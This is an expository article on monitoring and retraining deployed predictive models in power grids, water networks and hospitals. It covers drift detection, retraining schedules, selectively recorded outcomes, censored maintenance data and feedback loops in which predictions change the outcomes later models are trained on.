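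The reverse failure, missing a real change, is worse. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans by artificially introducing different kinds of drift. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, none of the monitors' readings changed. This follows from their design, since they used only the inputs and the model's scores, which depend only on the inputs. Monitors with this design would miss the same kind of change in a power grid or a hospital.

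Comparing inputs over time can find changes that error monitoring misses. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, simulated a water network modelled on part of Limassol, Cyprus, with 29 pressure sensors and leaks 7 to 19 mm wide. They trained models to predict the next reading, or one sensor's reading from the others, and checked whether a leak raised the errors. For small leaks this worked little better than chance, because the models still predicted well with the leak present. They also compared the readings directly by training a simple classifier to tell one week's readings from the next week's, and this revealed even the smallest leaks within about five days.

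Vaquet and colleagues used one-week windows, which all contain the same mix of weekdays and weekends. One-day windows flagged weekends as drift, and in windows of two weeks or more, the change of season outweighed the leak. Their results come from simulations with a single leak in each run, so detection could take longer in a real network.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In *McUDI*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024) identified the periods in which a failure-prediction model's error rate had changed, then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the data-centre records. The test detected 72% of these periods in the disk data and 90% in the job data. But it also raised an alarm in 91% of the disk periods without a change in error rate, and in practically all such job periods, so retraining on its alarms was almost the same as retraining on a schedule. Testing only the inputs that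 mattered most to the model reduced false alarms to 56% of the unchanged periods for disks, but hardly helped for jobs.

### Retraining a hospital admission model

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, examined how often a model needs retraining. They used records from one hospital near Perth, Western Australia, to predict at triage (the first assessment in the emergency department) which patients would be admitted. They trained the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested three versions of it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one version unchanged, retrained another every quarter, and retrained the third every half-year.

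The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Version | Mean AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Retrained half-yearly | 0.893 | 4.02 |
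| Retrained quarterly | 0.892 | 4.48 |

In 1,000 such pairs of patients, the unchanged model would rank about 875 correctly and the retrained ones about 892. This is a modest gain. The bed error, which is the gap between predicted and actual admissions in a day, fell much more, from about 12% of the hospital's roughly 60 daily admissions to about 7%. (The article's abstract gives the two retrained bed errors in reverse order.)

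At this hospital, retraining four times a year instead of twice made no measurable difference. Both retrained versions had the same training data before the first and third quarters of each year, so the extra updates could only show a benefit in the second and fourth. In a comparison that accounted for this, the difference in AUROC was 0.0009 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0034). The simulation didn't test yearly or monthly retraining, or updates triggered by a detector.

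The AUROC was also misleading about the unchanged model. The model's average AUROC of 0.875 was higher than its 0.860 on the 2016–2017 data, so a hospital monitoring only that figure would have seen no reason to retrain. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Halving every patient's predicted probability would leave the AUROC unchanged but would also halve the number of beds the model predicts.

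Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found a similar divergence at two German hospitals. Over several years, AUROC did not change significantly for delirium, sepsis or acute kidney injury, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. They weighed the benefits and harms of acting on the predictions and found no loss of clinical usefulness, so a measurable shift is not always a reason to retrain.

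An input monitor would have signalled a need to retrain the Perth hospital's model even when the AUROC did not. The PSI for patients' presenting complaints exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter, starting when the unchanged model still performed about as well as the retrained ones. An operator who retrained on every such alarm would have retrained almost every quarter.

### Schedules and triggers in other systems

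Retraining helps some models more than others. In the *McUDI* experiments, 25 scheduled updates raised the disk model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.91, while 14 updates raised the job model's from 0.83 to 0.87. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that continuous retraining is unnecessary for accurate or stable forecasts when one model learns from many related series. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), however, trains new models every month on two of its datasets, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training.

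Retraining only when a detector signals drift can save work, but how well this works depends on the detector. In the later data-centre experiments by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, one detector found no drift in a set of computing jobs, although retraining would have improved the AUROC by at least 4%. On another dataset, two detectors signalled drift so often that retraining each time used more energy than the fixed schedule.

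*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, published in June 2025, reports a more favourable result from data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Monitoring without outcome data detected shifts in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests, and updating the model when drift was detected significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

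Combining the two approaches is sensible because a slow schedule can catch drift that the detector misses, while alarms can prompt an earlier review. A schedule alone may be too slow. In the Perth study, performance fell most in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave, and a quarterly update could only respond after that quarter had ended.

### Electricity demand under lockdown

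The 2020 lockdowns severely tested electricity demand forecasting. In France, businesses closed in mid-March and weekday demand came to resemble Saturday demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares ways of adapting a model of the type that the French utility EDF used as its main forecasting tool. The model, trained on data up to August 2019, adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year and recent demand.

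One method was a Kalman filter, which tracks the uncertainty in each parameter and makes larger corrections when it is greater. In one version, the researchers accounted for a break on 16 March by sharply raising the uncertainty on that date. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
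| Fixed | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fixed, with correction from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter given the date of the break removed about three-fifths of the extra error in the first month and nearly nine-tenths in the second period, where extra error means error above the fixed model's level before lockdown. The ordinary filter adapted more slowly, so having the date made a large difference. Because people supplied that date, the experiment shows how much a model can recover once someone has recognized the change, but not how quickly a detector would have found it. The researchers also used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in daily operation would probably have been higher.

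Italy had locked down a week before France, and Obst and colleagues used Italian data to correct the French model in advance. On the first two days, this correction gave a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the filter with the break specified. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the correction was worse than no adaptation.

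The best forecast in the first month came from a mix that continually reweighted its models by their recent accuracy. One of these models treated every day as a Saturday. It was poor on its own, with an error of 6.09%, but it improved the mix because it forecast too little demand when most of the others forecast too much.

### When retraining does harm

Electricity meters correctly recorded the drop in demand during the COVID-19 lockdowns, but learning from those records could still make later forecasts worse, because the records alone don't show how long a change will last. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes forecasts for France and Germany, made in spring 2020, that carried the drop forward and accumulated errors as demand recovered. A version given the lockdown dates kept its underlying level near the pre-pandemic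 range and treated the drop, 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, as temporary. That version relied on hindsight, since nobody in March 2020 knew when the lockdowns would end.

Retraining can also erase what a model has learned about rare or seasonal conditions. A sliding window of 90 days that ends in December contains no summer, and a one-year window will usually lack the kind of cold spell that comes once in five years. Online updating has the same effect. In a running average with a forgetting factor of 0.99, updated daily, a year-old record has less than 3% of the weight of today's. The loss doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures until the rare condition returns, which is often when the grid or hospital is under most strain. The model can't be relied on to relearn during the event. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that online updating can be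 unreliable in extreme events, when useful samples are scarce, outcomes may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable.

Training on the full history keeps rare cases but dilutes recent ones. The Perth models retrained on everything since 2016, so by the last update the newest quarter made up only about 3% of the data. Williams and colleagues suggest that recent shifts may have been underrepresented as a result, and the retrained models' bed error rose over the six years. In the data-centre experiments, the choice between a sliding window and the full history changed the AUROC by no more than about 1.5%, but those records spanned a year at most, too short to show the effect of dropping a rare season from the training data. An operator can instead train on a recent window and permanently retain data from selected heatwaves, cold spells and epidemics, provided someone checks that the old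 cases still describe the system.

The worst outcome of retraining is that the model learns to treat a fault as normal. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) treats a leak as drift in the readings, and an alarm triggers retraining on data from around or after the alarm. If the pipe is still leaking, the updated detector may accept the leak as its new baseline and stop reporting it. After such an alarm, operators should first inspect the pipe and delay retraining until the repair is complete or engineers have confirmed a harmless cause. Statistical analysis cannot always identify the cause, because an attacker can sometimes make falsified records look like genuine drift.

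Sometimes the right response is to switch the model off. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite a hospital that shut down a sepsis model after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic.

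## Outcomes that are recorded only for some cases

Models are retrained on recorded outcomes, and in much of infrastructure an outcome is recorded only if someone checks. A water company learns what a buried pipe is made of when a crew digs it up, and a grid operator learns that a transformer is deteriorating when an engineer tests it. If a model's predictions determine where crews go, they also determine which outcomes the model later learns from.

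### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) state it formally in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be the recorded features of a case, let Y = 1 mean that it has a defect, and let D = 1 mean that someone inspected it. An operator wants P(Y=1|X), but a model trained on the recorded outcomes estimates P(Y=1|X, D=1), the chance of a defect among inspected cases. Much of the research concerns bail, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

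Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers and its model flags 100 of them. Engineers inspect those 100 and find that 30 are defective. Of the 900 that nobody inspects, another 18 are defective. If the utility records all 900 as healthy, the model seems to have caught every defective transformer, when it actually caught 30 of 48, or 62.5%. Retraining on these records treats the 18 as healthy examples, which makes the model less likely to flag others like them. Leaving out the 900 avoids the false labels, but then 30% of the training cases are defective, compared with 4.8% of the fleet, and the training data has no examples of the kind of transformer the model didn't flag.

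The inspection results alone don't show how many defects the model missed. Any number of the 900 uninspected transformers could be defective, so the model could have caught anywhere from 3% to 100% of the defects. A random audit narrows this range. The utility picks 90 of the 900 at random, inspects them, and uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts each defect ten times because each transformer had a one-in-ten chance of selection. On average the audit finds 1.8 defects, which weighting scales up to the correct figure of 18, but a single audit can be far from the average.

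| Defects found in the 90 | Estimated defects missed | Estimated share caught | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 75% | 30% |
| 2 | 20 | 60% | 29% |
| 3 | 30 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 or more | 40 or more | 43% or less | 10% |

An audit that finds no defects is therefore weak evidence that the model misses none. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with as many as 27 defects among the 900 transformers. The utility would have to inspect about 140 transformers instead of 90 to reduce the chance of finding no defects to 5%.

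### Lead pipes that nobody dug up

US water utilities must list the material of every service line, the pipe that joins a building to the water main, and they may use a predictive model instead of digging. Sohail (2026), in *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, examined the resulting records in New York State. New York City recorded a model as the basis for classifying 43,215 addresses and listed all of them as free of lead. Where city crews had physically checked pipes, they found lead in buildings of every era, at rates from 1.5% to 14.5%. Only 66 addresses in the state had both a model classification and a physical check, far too few to calculate the models' accuracy.

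Sohail instead applied the lead rates at physically checked addresses to model-cleared addresses with similar locations and buildings, which suggested that 1,150 to 1,450 of the 43,215 lines contain lead. The method assumes that, among similar addresses, the choice of where to dig was unrelated to what the pipe was made of. If crews went where something already looked wrong, the estimate is too high, and allowing for the age of buildings had already lowered it by about a third. The city may also have sent crews to all doubtful addresses and credited the model only with the ones it cleared, a sensible practice that would fit the records. Digging at 381 randomly chosen cleared addresses could be an inexpensive way to distinguish these possibilities, and would turn up about 10 to 13 lead lines if the estimate is right.

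*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model used in Flint, Michigan, that the researchers updated as crews reported what they found. Early crews went to homes that officials thought likely to have lead, and 165 of 171 excavations found it in the public part of the service line. Those homes were concentrated in three neighbourhoods, so they could not represent a city of more than 55,000 properties. The researchers therefore pressed for a cheaper inspection method, in which a truck loosens the soil with water and sucks it away, and chose some of the homes to give a representative sample.

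The model eventually reached an AUROC of 0.94, but the test homes came from the same partly hand-picked set as the training homes, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the city.

### Parts replaced before they fail

Maintenance also hides outcomes. When a crew replaces a working pump, nobody learns how long it would have lasted. The pump's record is right-censored, meaning that it gives only a minimum lifetime. Miller and Dubrawski (2019) note in *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* that, because of this practice, records of safety-critical equipment may contain few or no examples of failure.

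Suppose two of ten identical pumps fail, one after three years and one after four, and a crew replaces the other eight after five years while they still work. Treating the replacements as failures gives an average life of 4.7 years, and leaving them out gives 3.5. Both figures are too low, because the eight replaced pumps would have lasted longer than five years.

Survival models keep this information. A failed pump contributes the probability density of failing at its recorded age, and a replaced pump contributes the probability of lasting at least five years. If the failure rate doesn't change with age, the best estimate of average life is total running time divided by the number of failures, or 47/2 = 23.5 years. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to train a neural network on sensor histories.

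The estimate of 23.5 years depends on two assumptions. One is the constant failure rate, which records ending at five years cannot confirm. The other is that replaced pumps were no closer to failure than pumps of the same age and recorded condition that stayed in service. Predictive maintenance is likely to break this second assumption, because crews remove pumps that seem about to fail, sometimes on evidence that never enters the records. The model then overestimates how long pumps last. Measuring the wear on removed parts would recover some of the missing information. (Replacement also prevents the failure, which creates a separate problem for training.)

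Censoring does less harm when it is unrelated to a machine's condition. In *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009) studied 710 transformers, of which 62 had failed and 648 were still in service when the records ended in March 2008. That date was unrelated to the condition of any transformer.

The start of the records caused more difficulty, because they began in 1980 and omitted transformers that had failed before then. The older units in the data were therefore all survivors. Hong and colleagues corrected for this left truncation by dividing each older unit's contribution to the likelihood by its probability of surviving to 1980. For a transformer installed in 1960 that failed in 1990, the contribution is f(30)/(1 − F(20)), where f is the density of failure at a given age and F(20) is the probability of failing within 20 years. The correction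 was not enough for one manufacturer, where 27 of the 28 units dated from before 1980. In the fitted model, these transformers became less likely to fail as they aged, which contradicts what engineers know about insulation, so the researchers left the group out of the final model.

### Inspections that return to the same places

Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, studied a Brazilian electricity supplier's search for power theft and faulty meters. The supplier had inspected about 620,000 of its 3.6 million customers at least once. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish inspected customers from the rest, and scored it on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Location alone gave a score of 0.22, just above the warning level of 0.2 proposed in earlier work, and all features together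 gave 0.27. More inspections in the same neighbourhoods would enlarge the training data without making it more representative. The scores show that the groups differ, but not how much this harms the detection model's predictions.

If past finds also determine where inspectors go next, the imbalance can sustain itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process for software that allocates police patrols, and the mathematics also apply to a repair crew. Suppose an urn holds one ball for each fault found so far in districts A and B. Every morning the utility draws a ball, sends its crew to that ball's district and puts the ball back. If the crew finds a fault, the utility adds another ball for that district.

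When faults are equally common in both districts, the share of visits to each settles at a random level, and the number of balls each district starts with determines how likely each level is. If each starts with one ball, every split is equally likely. When visits find a fault 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the crew eventually goes only to B.

That result describes the very long run. Starting from ten balls each and growing at the average rates, the urn would need more than 300 billion finds before B received 90% of the visits. When fault rates are this close, the lasting influence of the earliest records matters more in practice. Forgetting old records speeds up the runaway, because the total stops growing and a small advantage can compound. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of removal after every round. Eventually, every simulated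 patrol went to an area that should have received 56.7% of them.

Including faults that customers report reduces the error, because these reports don't depend on where the crew went. If customer reports and faults that the crew finds are weighted equally, and the fault rates are still 10% and 11%, the formula derived by Ensign and colleagues gives district A 46.4% of the visits, close to the correct 47.6%. They also propose a correction that keeps each fault the crew finds in the training data with a probability equal to the other district's share of visits. If A receives 90% of the visits, only a tenth of the faults found there are kept. This has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting, and in their simulations it brought the allocation back to roughly the correct level.

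A utility can also take the simpler step of logging visits that found nothing, which the urn omits. It can then divide finds by visits in each district and compare the two rates directly, as long as its crew keeps going to both.

### Retraining only on readings without alarms

An anomaly detector can also restrict its own training data. Because nobody labels most of a water plant's readings, engineers may retrain the detector only on readings that raised no alarm, to keep attacks out of the training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that attack readings mixed into supposedly normal training data can weaken the boundary between normal and abnormal. But the filter does not stop an attacker who stays below the alarm level, and it removes legitimate readings that are merely unusual. If a plant runs its backup pump a few days a year and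 the pressure triggers an alarm each time, the filter discards the readings from those days. The detector never learns that running the backup pump is normal, and staff get the same false alarms the next year.

Repeated filtering can narrow the range of readings a detector treats as normal, even when the plant has no rare states. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve and the detector raises an alarm beyond two standard deviations, which flags 4.6% of normal readings. Once those readings are removed, the data look less variable, so the retrained detector sets tighter limits and flags 7.9%. If engineers repeat the process with new data, the rate eventually settles near 15%. If the detector starts with a limit of three standard deviations, the effect is negligible.

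A lasting change in the plant is more serious, because the filter may exclude most of the data the detector needs to adapt. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. They set the alarm limit so that only 1% of the normal training readings exceeded it. In the later test period, four of the detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings. With those four, training only on unflagged readings would have discarded about four-fifths of the data on the plant's new normal behavior.

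Updating on every reading brings back the risk of learning from an attack. Shi and colleagues compared policies for updating the reference that defines normal prediction errors, across 15 combinations of detector and dataset. The average AUROC was 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 when every detector updated except during heavy alarm activity. It was 0.809 when only detectors whose typical errors had become persistently large updated, with the same pauses. Updating unnecessarily lowered one detector's AUROC on SWaT from 0.887 to 0.518, while updating raised another's, on a different dataset, from 0.450 to 0.785. The rule for choosing which detectors to update used the complete recordings, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. In a separate trial on batch processes, the rule selected 17 recordings for updating, but updating helped in only 5 of them.

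*DAICS* (2020) instead has a technician decide which alarms were false. Once the technician confirms that a flagged state is legitimate, the detector adds it to its list of known equipment states and adjusts its predictions. This keeps the rare states that a filter would discard, but an oversensitive detector can produce more alarms than the technician has time to check.

### The cost of finding out

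In the transformer example, the utility inspects an average of 50 unflagged transformers for each defect it finds, compared with just over three flagged ones. Some inspections also require taking equipment out of service. The operator can choose inspection dates that suit the network, as long as the transformers are selected at random. A random audit is safer than a holdout group, whose cases staff handle without the model's advice, because the audit adds inspections without withholding any from the flagged cases.

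Inspecting first can even save money when acting on a wrong prediction is expensive. In Flint, a truck inspection cost as little as $250, while a full excavation that found a safe pipe cost $2,500. Abernethy and colleagues calculated that if 77% of homes had hazardous pipes, inspecting every home first would reduce the cost per replaced pipe from $5,747 to $5,325.

The US Environmental Protection Agency already requires utilities to check a random sample of the lines they list as lead-free on weaker evidence, such as a model's prediction (EPA, 2024). Utilities with fewer than 1,500 such lines must check at least 20% of them, and no utility has to check more than 384. If 384 checks find no lead, the true rate is probably below 0.8%, but a pool of 50,000 lines could still contain 390 lead pipes. Utilities on the standard schedule have until the end of 2034 to finish the checks. EPA's *LCRI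 Service Line Inventories* (2026) encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, and suggests basing a model on a random sample of inspected lines.

Ricou and Epstein (2026), in *Don't look now*, point out that each utility in these audits draws its own sample and may substitute another address when it can't get access, which lets it avoid inconvenient ones. They propose fixing the order of selection, including substitutes, with a random number published after the utility has committed to its list. Random selection does not help if the inspection can't detect the problem. For example, looking at the outside of a pipe will not reveal a lead lining. Ricou and Epstein estimate that a national audit of 63,510 lines would cost 1.23% of one year's federal pipe-replacement funds. But the formula that distributes those funds can discourage states from identifying unknown pipes. They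 estimate that Indiana loses $75.50 a year for each one it identifies, because its unknown pipes turn out to contain less lead than the formula assumes.

Inverse-probability weighting of existing records takes little work, but it requires every kind of case to have had some chance of inspection. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that selective labels often violate this requirement, and no weight can make up for cases that nobody ever inspects. Very small chances also cause problems. If a transformer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of inspection and was inspected, its record gets a weight of 1,000, which also multiplies the effect of any mistake in that record.

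Weighting also fails if inspectors acted on signs that the records omit, such as a smell of burning oil. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial solution when similar cases are assigned to different inspectors roughly at random, since one inspector may open a transformer that another would leave closed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for some measures of error when hidden information influenced the choice of what to inspect.

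De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest recording cases as negative when experts consistently decline to investigate them. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-protection hotline. It made little difference with the real outcomes. It made a large difference with artificial outcomes, but these were designed so that the experts were right. For New York's pipes, the same approach would mean assuming that the lines nobody digs up contain no lead, which is the point in doubt.

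Simulations can provide examples of failures that no operator wants to wait for. Adding simulated leaks to a software model of a water network, for example, is a cheaper and safer way to train a detector than damaging a live main. But simulations contain only the faults that their designers thought to include. Abernethy and colleagues simulated the uninspected part of Flint by assigning pipe materials based on similar inspected homes. That allowed them to compare inspection strategies, but only digging at some of the uninspected homes could show whether they differed from the inspected ones in ways the records had missed.

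## Predictions that change the outcomes they are trained on

When a crew replaces a pump because a model predicts that it will soon fail, the maintenance log shows no failure, and a model retrained on that log learns that such pumps are safer than they are. The log records the outcome accurately, but that outcome followed a replacement, and the operator needs to know what would happen if the pump were left in place.

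### From one score to the next

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a causal model of the problem for hospital risk scores. Staff record a patient's features x, and software calculates a score ρ, the estimated probability of a bad outcome such as an emergency admission. Staff then act on the score. They can change the patient's medication but not their age, and they may also change things the software has no record of. The patient's actual risk depends on the features after these actions. Later, analysts fit the next version of the score to the features recorded before the actions and the outcomes that followed the actions.

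Let g(ρ, x) be the patient's features after staff have acted, and let f be the function that turns features into risk. Before any score exists, a model fitted to the records estimates f(x), the risk under ordinary care. Every later version estimates f(g(ρ, x)), where ρ is the previous version's score. For a given type of patient, the process reduces to

next score = h(current score), where h(ρ) = f(g(ρ, x))

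Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. If a drug raises the risk of admission, for example, the first risk score reflects that danger, and doctors take high-scoring patients off the drug. Those patients then do better, so the next version of the score underestimates the danger, and doctors have less reason to intervene.

If a higher score prompts more action and action lowers risk, the resulting risk h(ρ) falls as the score ρ rises, and exactly one score satisfies h(ρ) = ρ. The scores settle at this fixed point if any change in the score produces a clearly smaller change in the resulting risk, because each overshoot is then smaller than the last. If the slope of h at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score is the fixed point itself.

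Suppose patients have an untreated risk of 0.4, and staff reduce that risk in proportion to the score, so that a score of 0.4 leads them to remove 40% of it. Then h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.4ρ, and the fixed point is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286. Alternatively, the hospital might treat everyone who scores above 0.3, which cuts their risk to 0.1.

| Version | Score, proportional action | Actual risk | Score, threshold at 0.3 | Actual risk |
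|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.304 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.278 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.278 | 0.289 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With proportional action, the distance from 0.286 shrinks by three-fifths at each update. With the threshold, the scores alternate between 0.4 and 0.1 for ever. Every second version leaves these patients untreated, and 400 in every 1,000 have the bad outcome instead of 100. (The theorem assumes smooth responses, so a hard threshold lies outside it, but a smooth response that is steep enough around 0.3 has the same effect.)

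Retraining also does harm when the scores settle. If the hospital had kept version 1, proportional action would have held the risk at 0.24. Retraining raises it to 0.286, because a lower score prompts less action. The settled score accurately predicts only the risk that remains after the hospital acts on it. Liley and colleagues also construct an example in which 42.8% of patients have the bad outcome under the settled score, compared with 42.3% under another score that requires the same amount of intervention. The gap is small, but it shows that a settled score does not always make the best use of treatment.

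Naive updating can also make a better modelling method look worse. In one simulation, a crude score with only two possible values had an average error of 0.124 in predicting untreated risk. A more suitable model would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had intervened, but its error was 0.215 when it was trained on records made after staff had acted on the crude score. A hospital that saw only the 0.124 and the 0.215 might go back to the cruder method.

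*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of SPARRA, a score that general practitioners in Scotland use to find patients at risk of emergency admission. The researchers trained it on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see scores from the previous version. If doctors had successfully helped patients with some risk factor, the new version would underestimate the risk from that factor. The researchers did not estimate how much the old score had altered the data. To guard against underestimation, they suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This slightly reduces accuracy, and a patient whose risk has truly fallen may keep the old, higher score.

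### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats the general case, in which predictions can push outcomes toward or away from what was predicted. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers crowd onto the road it recommends.

Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the previous version produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model as

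ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes as the data or parameters change. In the proportional example, if error is measured as half the squared error, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.4, so retraining converges. In the threshold example, any move of the score across 0.3, however small, changes the risk by 0.3, so no finite ε exists.

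Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the limit on ε for partial feedback, which is weaker than the fully performative theory assumes.

A stable model can have a higher error than an unstable one, and neither stability nor low error shows that people are better off. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts probabilities of 0.5 + θ for one group and 0.5 − θ for another, and the true probabilities are 0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2θ). The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the predictions of 0.75 and 0.25 are exactly right. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 0.83 for a group whose true probability is 0.77. The model is overconfident at that value, but its predictions move the two groups' true probabilities further apart,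 which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

### Losses in simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated how much performance hospitals' predictive models might lose. They used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate clinicians acting on predictions of death or acute kidney injury. They varied how often the clinicians followed the model and how well the interventions worked.

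| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once, after its use | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model is in use | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity here is the share of survivors the model leaves unflagged when its threshold is set to catch 90% of deaths. It probably falls because successful treatment adds survivors who had the same features as patients who die. A model trained on these records separates the two groups less accurately, so catching the same share of deaths means flagging more survivors.

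In the scenarios with two models, the problem is not limited to a team that retrains its own model. A kidney-injury model can alter the data that another team uses to build a mortality model years later. When both models are in use, each can lower the other's accuracy even if neither is updated.

Vaid and colleagues conclude that no updating method appears to work in every setting. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, they recommend simulating a model's updating strategy at each hospital before introducing it, and recording how and when predictions influence decisions. Because the study used real admissions but assumed how staff would respond to predictions, its ranges only estimate what could happen under those assumptions. Real hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much doing so will help.

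### Signals that survive retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes a more optimistic case. Suppose that the average outcome for a case with features x is

s(x) + b × score(x)

where s(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and b is the strength of the feedback. Repeated retraining leads to a score of s(x)/(1 − b), provided that b lies between −1 and 1. The proportional example has s = 0.4 and b = −0.4, which gives 0.286 again. A patient with an untreated risk of 0.2 ends up with a score of 0.143. Retraining has divided both scores by 1.4, so it has preserved their order.

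This helps a hospital that uses the score only to rank patients, for instance to choose the 50 who most need a visit, but not one that acts on a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the patient whose untreated risk is 0.4 would no longer qualify.

Hardt also shows how to recover the untreated risk from two updates. In the example, the score first changes by −0.16 and then by +0.064. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.4, which is b. Subtracting b times the first score from the second score gives 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4, the untreated risk. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between updates. If the patients or their care also drift, the ratio no longer measures the feedback alone. Sampling error would also distort it.

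For stronger feedback, a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge. A penalty of size δ divides each new score by 1 + δ, so retraining converges as long as |b| < 1 + δ. The scores then need rescaling before anyone can read them as probabilities. Another method rescales all the scores together to a fixed overall size after each update. It recovers the ranking however strong the feedback is, but the proof covers only positive feedback, as when a video site's predictions of popularity make videos popular. It doesn't cover preventive treatment or maintenance, which produce negative feedback.

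The most serious limitation is that retraining can reverse the ranking of cases that respond differently to action. Suppose patient A has an untreated risk of 0.4 and responds strongly to treatment (b = −0.9), while patient B has a risk of 0.3 and doesn't respond at all (b = 0). Retraining lowers A's score to 0.21 and leaves B's at 0.3, so staff now give priority to the patient they can't help. Hardt allows for such differences in the formulas and acknowledges that the stable point may then differ in direction from the original signal. The results are proofs about idealized retraining with unlimited data, and Hardt reports no experiments.

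### Accurate predictions that do harm

Harmful action can also make a model look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment with palliative radiotherapy. The centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

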